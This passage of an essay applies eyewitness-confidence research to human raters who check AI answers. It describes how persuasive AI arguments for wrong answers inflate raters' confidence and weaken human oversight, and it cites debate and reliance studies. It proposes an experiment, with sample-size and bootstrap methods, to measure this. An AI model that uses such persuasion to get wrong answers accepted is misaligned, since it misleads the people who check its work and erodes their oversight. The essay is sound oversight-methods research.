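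If a tenth of the items are planted, raters spend a tenth of their time on answers that the developer already knows are right or wrong. Planting wrong answers also raises their base rate. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time and a developer adds 100 wrong answers to 900 real ones. The share of wrong answers rises from 5 to 14.5 percent, and raters who notice may become more suspicious of everything. This may make them more vigilant, but accuracy at each level of confidence will no longer match what it would be on the real answers, unless the developer corrects for the base rate.

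The planted answers also have to resemble the AI's own mistakes. An absurd one is like a bearded man in a lineup for a clean-shaven culprit. Raters will reject it easily, and the developer will overestimate how well they catch errors. In lineups, fillers who look nothing like the culprit can make a witness more confident in a mistaken identification, which is called the dud effect. Poor decoys might likewise make a rater who has to choose among several answers more confident in a wrong one.

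### Keeping the first rating

Recording confidence before the argument helps only if nobody overwrites it afterwards. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from pictures, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's help. Their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. If a rating form saves only the final rating, nobody can measure such a rise, and the rater probably can't reconstruct it, since witnesses who are praised misremember how sure they were. Saving both ratings takes only one extra database column.

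When a rater judges the same item twice, her second rating is not an independent opinion, because she remembers her first answer, much as a witness at a second lineup recognises the suspect from the first. If she has also read the AI's argument, her second rating partly repeats the AI's opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this kind of anchoring among crowdworkers, whose labels on a deliberately ambiguous task followed a language model's suggestions.

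Seeing an AI's answer can make a rater agree with it more often while making that agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, a rater working alone is right on 70 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 62 percent of the questions, and 90 percent of the agreed answers are right. Now suppose the rater sees the AI's answer and, when she disagrees, switches to it half of the time, slightly more than the 44 percent in the face-matching experiment. They then agree on 81 percent of the questions, but only 84 percent of the agreed answers are right.

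### What if the rater had no idea?

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that a first rating is not worth preserving if the rater knew nothing when she made it, because the argument she reads next may be her only useful information.

A rater's low initial confidence helps in interpreting her later confidence, as Wixted and Wells argue about hesitant witnesses. If her confidence rises from 50 to 95 percent after she reads an argument for the AI's answer, the increase came from the argument. Unless she checked something in it, her label is close to a copy of the AI's answer, and the developer should send the label to an expert or give it little weight. If she looked up a reference and found that it supported the answer, the increase may be justified, so the form should ask what she checked.

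An AI also has the most influence on people whose first confidence ratings are low. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* analyzes 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42 percent. Only 27 people took part, but this is the pattern developers would need to use low first ratings as a warning of AI influence.

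The reply works only for raters who are aware of what they don't know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these defects, because their checks were too general to reveal them or because they misread the evidence. Their confidence would have wrongly reassured a developer about the defective work.

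Later ratings are sometimes better than first ones. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who started out very sure were more accurate and less confident after the conversations, so a developer who kept only the first ratings would have lost this improvement. Developers have reason to distrust a rater's later certainty if the rater was unsure at first, but high initial confidence is reassuring only on tasks where confident raters have already turned out to be right.

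### How police adopted the rules

Police departments have had these rules for more than 25 years, so their experience gives some idea of how a safeguard spreads. Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification*, surveyed American police agencies in 2021, mostly about their practices in 2019. Only 187 agencies replied, 22 percent of those contacted, and many questions were put to only some of them.

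| Photo lineups | Share of agencies |
|---|---|
| Collect a statement of the witness's confidence | 84% |
| Warn that the culprit may not be there | 86% |
| Prohibit feedback to the witness | 63% |
| Tell the witness not to look for the culprit online | 35% |

Agencies commonly record a witness's confidence, but they less often meet the conditions that make it informative. Twenty-seven percent of agencies said that the officer running the lineup knew the suspect's position. More than half said that the case detective knew which photograph was the suspect's, which is harmless only if someone else runs the lineup. An agency can therefore record a confidence statement that its officer has inflated.

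Understanding the rule was not why agencies adopted it. More than half did not know of the research showing that initial confidence predicts accuracy. Small agencies were more likely than large ones to know of it (54 percent against 29 percent) but less likely to collect confidence statements (80 percent against 94 percent). When agencies set or changed their policies on photo lineups, 68 percent turned to local prosecutors, and 4 percent used the National Research Council's 2014 report on eyewitness identification. This suggests that the people best able to spread a safeguard among raters are those who use the labels, because they can refuse labels that come without a first rating.

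The share of agencies with a written policy for photo lineups is now 92 percent, up from 36 percent in a similar survey about a decade earlier. But the share that give witnesses the warning barely changed (84 to 86 percent), and the share that record confidence at showups fell from 85 to 72 percent. The two surveys asked about confidence slightly differently, which may explain some of the fall. Amendola and colleagues suggest that ignorance of the research might also explain it.

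These figures probably overstate how well police follow the safeguards. Senior officers answered for their agencies, so the survey describes policy better than practice, and agencies that take the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply. In *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement*, Amendola (2026) urges agencies to record confidence immediately and word for word, with no feedback. A police chief has to trust every officer to do this, but a developer can build a form that hides the AI's argument until the rater has entered her answer and confidence, and then locks both.

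## How would one measure this in raters?

A form that locks a rater's first judgement before showing her the AI's argument would also collect the data needed to test whether the argument contaminates her confidence. No one appears to have published that test using CAC curves, though a few studies come close. Deering and colleagues point out that even eyewitness researchers have seldom drawn CAC curves for people who received misleading information.

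### How close have researchers come?

Tan and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level of confidence for people nobody tried to influence. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, did the same for people who saw a verdict without reasons. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, each with a verdict supposedly from an AI or a person. Half the verdicts were wrong. People followed 76 percent of the right verdicts and 43 percent of the wrong ones. They were more accurate when they were more confident, whether they believed the verdict came from an AI or a person.

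This is encouraging, but the researchers chose faces that people in an earlier study had classified correctly 64 to 84 percent of the time. Koriat found that confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy on such items, and the face study can't show what happens with faces that most people misclassify. It also had no group that rated confidence without seeing a verdict.

The closest design is in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-eight people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser then argued for a randomly chosen answer over three rounds, and the person judged the claim again. The published counts show how many people agreed with the adviser's answer before and after the argument.

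| Adviser's answer | Held it before | Held it after |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The arguments increased people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.67, while their criterion for accepting an answer fell from about 0 to −0.66. An equal push towards every answer would have this effect, as when an officer steers a witness towards the suspect without knowing whether the suspect is guilty.

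After people heard the single adviser, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. People scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. They were most overconfident when they stated more than 80 percent confidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a similar problem among judges who saw only excerpts from a story. These judges were overconfident when they were 90 to 100 percent sure, whether they heard one adviser or two debaters, human or AI.

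The best evidence against contamination comes from Marusich and colleagues, who predicted before collecting data that persuasive explanations would weaken the relation between confidence and accuracy. They found no evidence of this. However, their participants got feedback after every decision. The analysis also combined decisions to follow the AI with decisions to reject it, so it could have missed a change that occurred only in confident acceptances.

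The study by Rahman and colleagues had no group that judged the claims a second time without hearing an argument. But its data and those of Jones and colleagues are public, so someone could draw rough curves from them before recruiting any raters.

### A study, step by step

A developer could fill the gaps with an experiment like this one.

1. Choose questions with known answers. For each question, find one right and one wrong answer that the AI has actually given.
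2. Give each rater 40 of these answers, 20 right and 20 wrong. Half of the raters see the right answer to a given question, and the other half see the wrong one.
3. Show each answer without saying where it came from. The rater accepts or rejects it and states her confidence from 0 to 100, and the form locks both.
4. Have her look at the answer again. Chance decides which of three groups she is in. The no-argument group gets no new information, the bare-answer group learns only that an AI gave this answer, and the argument group also reads the AI's suggestive argument for it.
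5. Ask her again whether she accepts the answer and how confident she is.
6. Plot accuracy against confidence for each group, before and after, with separate curves for accepted and rejected answers.

Using both a right and a wrong answer to each question keeps the wrong answers from all falling on the hardest questions. Pearson and colleagues did much the same by showing each face with a right verdict to some people and a wrong one to others. Giving every rater equal numbers of right and wrong answers also avoids a problem that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes. The AI adviser in that study was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so some judges heard more bad advice than others, and the researchers had to correct for this afterwards.

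The no-argument group shows how much ratings change when people look at an answer a second time. The bare-answer group separates the effect of trust in the AI from the effect of its reasons. The developer should assign raters, rather than items, to groups, because a rater who has read arguments for some answers may become more trusting or more suspicious of the other answers.

The AI should get the same instruction for right and wrong answers, and its arguments for each should be about equally long. Raters should not learn how they did until the end. The confidence question has to be worded identically in every group, which is easy to get wrong. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a programming error gave two groups slightly different instructions for the confidence scale.

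Accepted and rejected answers need separate curves because confidence usually predicts accuracy less well for rejections than for identifications. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* makes the same separation for witnesses who see a single suspect, the closest task in eyewitness research to accepting or rejecting one answer. An argument for an answer may also affect the two curves differently. A rater who still rejects an answer after reading a good argument for it may have a strong reason, so the remaining rejections could become more accurate while the acceptances become less accurate.

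Mickes's experiment in which students counted faces suggests what to expect from unaided raters, because some of the students later saw a single face instead of a lineup. Of those shown the "perpetrator", 49 percent identified him with the highest confidence, while 10 percent of those shown an innocent man identified him with the same confidence. If half of these students had seen the perpetrator, such identifications would have been right about 83 percent of the time. Confident identifications from a lineup were more accurate.

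The design probably understates the harm that arguments do in ordinary rating work, because stating a judgement first may protect raters, as it protected Yan's trainee teachers. A fourth group that reads the argument before giving any rating would show how much difference judging first makes.

### An invented example

Suppose raters in the argument group judge 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and that "high confidence" means 90 or more. All numbers here are invented.

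| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted with high confidence | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted with high confidence | 20 of 500 (4%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
| Accuracy of confident acceptances if half of the answers are right | 91% | 75% |
| Accuracy of confident acceptances if 90% are right | 98.9% | 96.5% |

In the experiment, confident acceptances were wrong one time in 11 before the arguments and one time in four afterwards, a 15-point fall in accuracy. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time in real use, Bayes's theorem implies a fall of only about 2 points, to 96.5 percent. A developer who saw only that final figure would probably be content.

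The wrong answers are no less dangerous than before. Of 1,000 real answers, 100 would be wrong, and raters would confidently accept 26 of those instead of 4, even though catching them is the main reason to employ raters. Confident acceptances would also rise from 364 to 746, so a team that sends the rest to an expert would have far fewer answers to review and might see this as progress.

Measuring discriminability would not reveal the problem either. If we count only confident acceptances, d′ is about 1.5 both before and after the arguments, because the change in this example is equivalent to raters lowering their standard for saying "certain".

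A report on raters should therefore give the two acceptance rates separately (here 80 and 26 percent), along with the counts behind them and the base rate. Readers can then work out the accuracy for whatever base rate they expect. Rath and colleagues drew accuracy curves for base rates of 25, 50 and 75 percent.

Dividing the rate of confident acceptance for right answers by the rate for wrong answers gives a number that stays the same at every base rate, as long as raters behave the same way at each one. In the example, a confident acceptance was 10 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one before the arguments, and about 3 times as likely afterwards. Mickes calls this number the diagnosticity ratio. She warns against using it to choose between procedures, because it rises when people become more cautious, but recommends it for judging how far to trust a particular decision.

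The example also shows why half of the answers in the study should be wrong, even if few are wrong in real use. With a realistic mixture of 900 right and 100 wrong answers, the developer would expect only 4 confident errors before the arguments. Chance alone could easily make that 1 or 8, so the count would be too uncertain for a useful comparison.

### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose that confident acceptances are right 90 percent of the time and the developer wants to estimate this to within 3 points either way, with the usual 95 percent interval. The number of confident acceptances needed is

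$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

This formula assumes that every judgement is independent, as it roughly is when each witness sees one lineup. A rater makes many judgements, and if she is careless or knows the subject well, this affects all of them. The required number therefore has to be multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of confident acceptances per rater. The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike one rater's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different raters) to 1 (all right or all wrong together).

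In the invented example, 22 percent of first judgements are confident acceptances, so a rater who judges 40 answers makes about 9. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the developer needs 1.8 times as many confident acceptances, or about 690. Each group then needs about 80 raters, who together make roughly 3,100 judgements.

The 0.1 is a guess, and it may be too low for wrong answers with persuasive arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that its 21 human judges varied much more in accuracy when an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. A small pilot study would give a better estimate.

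Eyewitness researchers often use simulations to choose their sample size. For *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022) fitted a signal detection model to data from an earlier experiment, used the model to simulate data for different numbers of participants, and checked whether they could detect the difference they were looking for. They chose 500 people per condition. A developer could do the same with the pilot data, adding differences between raters and between questions to the model.

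Researchers put an interval around each point on the curve with the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the data they already have. *US line-ups outperform UK line-ups* gives an example in which 150 of 500 witnesses confidently picked the guilty suspect. The computer simulates the 500 lineups 10,000 times, with a 30 percent chance of a confident pick in each, so one simulation might give 157 picks and another 141. It does the same for lineups without the culprit and recalculates the accuracy each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. *pyWitness 1.0* describes a Python toolkit that does this automatically for CAC and ROC curves.

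In the invented example, this method gives an interval of about 87 to 94 percent before the arguments and 73 to 78 percent afterwards. But for raters the intervals would be too narrow, because the method treats their judgements as independent. The computer should instead draw whole raters, keeping all of each rater's judgements together. It should draw questions the same way, because a single misleading question can produce dozens of confident errors. Recruiting more raters will not make up for having only 20 questions.

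### Too few ratings at one level

Even a large study may have few ratings at some levels of confidence. In one of Mickes's experiments, 302 people watched a video of a carjacking. Of those who recalled no details about the culprit, only two identified someone with high confidence. Both were right, but two people are too few to show that such witnesses are 100 percent accurate, so Mickes merged them with people who were less sure.

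Rath and colleagues had the same trouble in experiments where each person made several judgements. Students decided whether a fingerprint from a crime scene matched a suspect's, and some of them saw the suspect's print among three fillers. In the first experiment, with 347 students, matches to the suspect made with 91 to 100 percent confidence were right 93 percent of the time with fillers and 75 percent without, a significant difference. The second experiment tested 105 forensic science students, and the gap was larger, 92 percent against 67, but not significant. If a developer ran a study of that size and found no significant effect of arguments, the result would be weak evidence that arguments are harmless.

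Merging confidence levels helps, but a developer who chooses the boundaries after seeing the data can make a curve look steeper or flatter. It's better to fix three or four levels in advance. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* used 0–50, 51–80 and 81–100, and bootstrapped the difference in accuracy between levels. Accuracy was higher at the higher confidence level in 11 of 12 comparisons. The same method would test whether raters' confidence predicts their accuracy.

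### Which items make the curve misleading?

Combining easy and hard questions can make confidence look informative when it isn't. Suppose raters are right on 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones, however confident they say they are. If there are equal numbers of each, and raters state high confidence on 80 percent of the easy questions and 20 percent of the hard ones, their overall accuracy is 67 percent at low confidence and 88 percent at high confidence.

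A developer who can't tell which questions are hard can still use that curve, as long as the mix of questions stays the same. If the next batch contains only hard questions, accuracy will be 60 percent at every confidence level. The developer should therefore have other raters judge the items beforehand, and should plot easy, hard and misleading items separately. Marusich and colleagues found that confidence was a better guide when people predicted someone's income than when they predicted whether a student would pass a course, so a curve for one task may not hold for another, even when the raters do both in the same way.

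Choosing items by the rater's own confidence causes a different problem, regression to the mean, which probably explains part of the rise in confidence among the unsure students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. Average confidence on the questions about which students had been most confident also fell, from 91 percent before the conversations to 86 percent afterwards. It would be a mistake to plot either set of ratings as if the items had not been selected by confidence. Drawing items at random avoids the problem, and the no-argument group shows how much ratings change without an argument.

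The same caution applies to dividing raters' answers by initial confidence during the analysis. To learn whether arguments do more harm to raters who began unsure, a developer has to compare those raters with raters in the no-argument group who began equally unsure, not with their own first ratings.

### What would the results mean?

Before collecting data, the developer should decide how large a change would matter, such as a 5-point fall in the accuracy of confident acceptances. The table lists the main possibilities.

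| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with confidence at first, then confident acceptances become less accurate in the argument group only | Suggestive arguments contaminate confidence |
| Confident acceptances fall in accuracy by the same amount in the bare-answer and argument groups | Raters defer to the AI, and its reasons make little difference |
| Confident acceptances fall in accuracy by the same amount in all three groups | Rating an answer twice changes confidence by itself |
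| In the argument group, d′ rises and confident acceptances are more common and at least as accurate | The arguments give raters evidence they can use |
| Accuracy is the same at every level of confidence before anyone reads an argument | Raters' confidence is uninformative on these items |

If the arguments do contaminate confidence, the developer can compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to see whether the problem can be fixed. If both rates rise while d′ stays the same, as in the invented example, the raters can still tell good answers from bad ones as well as before, and the developer can recover much of the lost accuracy by trusting only ratings above, say, 97 instead of 90. This works only if raters make fine enough distinctions at the top of the scale instead of all writing 100. If only the rate for wrong answers rises, d′ has fallen, and a stricter cut-off cannot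 restore the raters' lost ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

If reading arguments raises raters' d′ but makes their confident acceptances less accurate, the developer might still let raters read the arguments to get better labels. To decide which labels to check, the developer could use the confidence ratings they gave before reading, or a new confidence-accuracy curve measured afterward.

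A flat confidence-accuracy curve before raters see the arguments is the hardest result to interpret, because a small study will often miss a real difference. The confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between high- and low-confidence ratings has to be narrow enough to rule out a useful difference. Even then, the flat curve may come from pooling ordinary questions with misleading ones. If the curve is flat for each kind of question separately, the developer has no reason to protect the raters' first impressions, and can judge the arguments by whether they make the labels more accurate.
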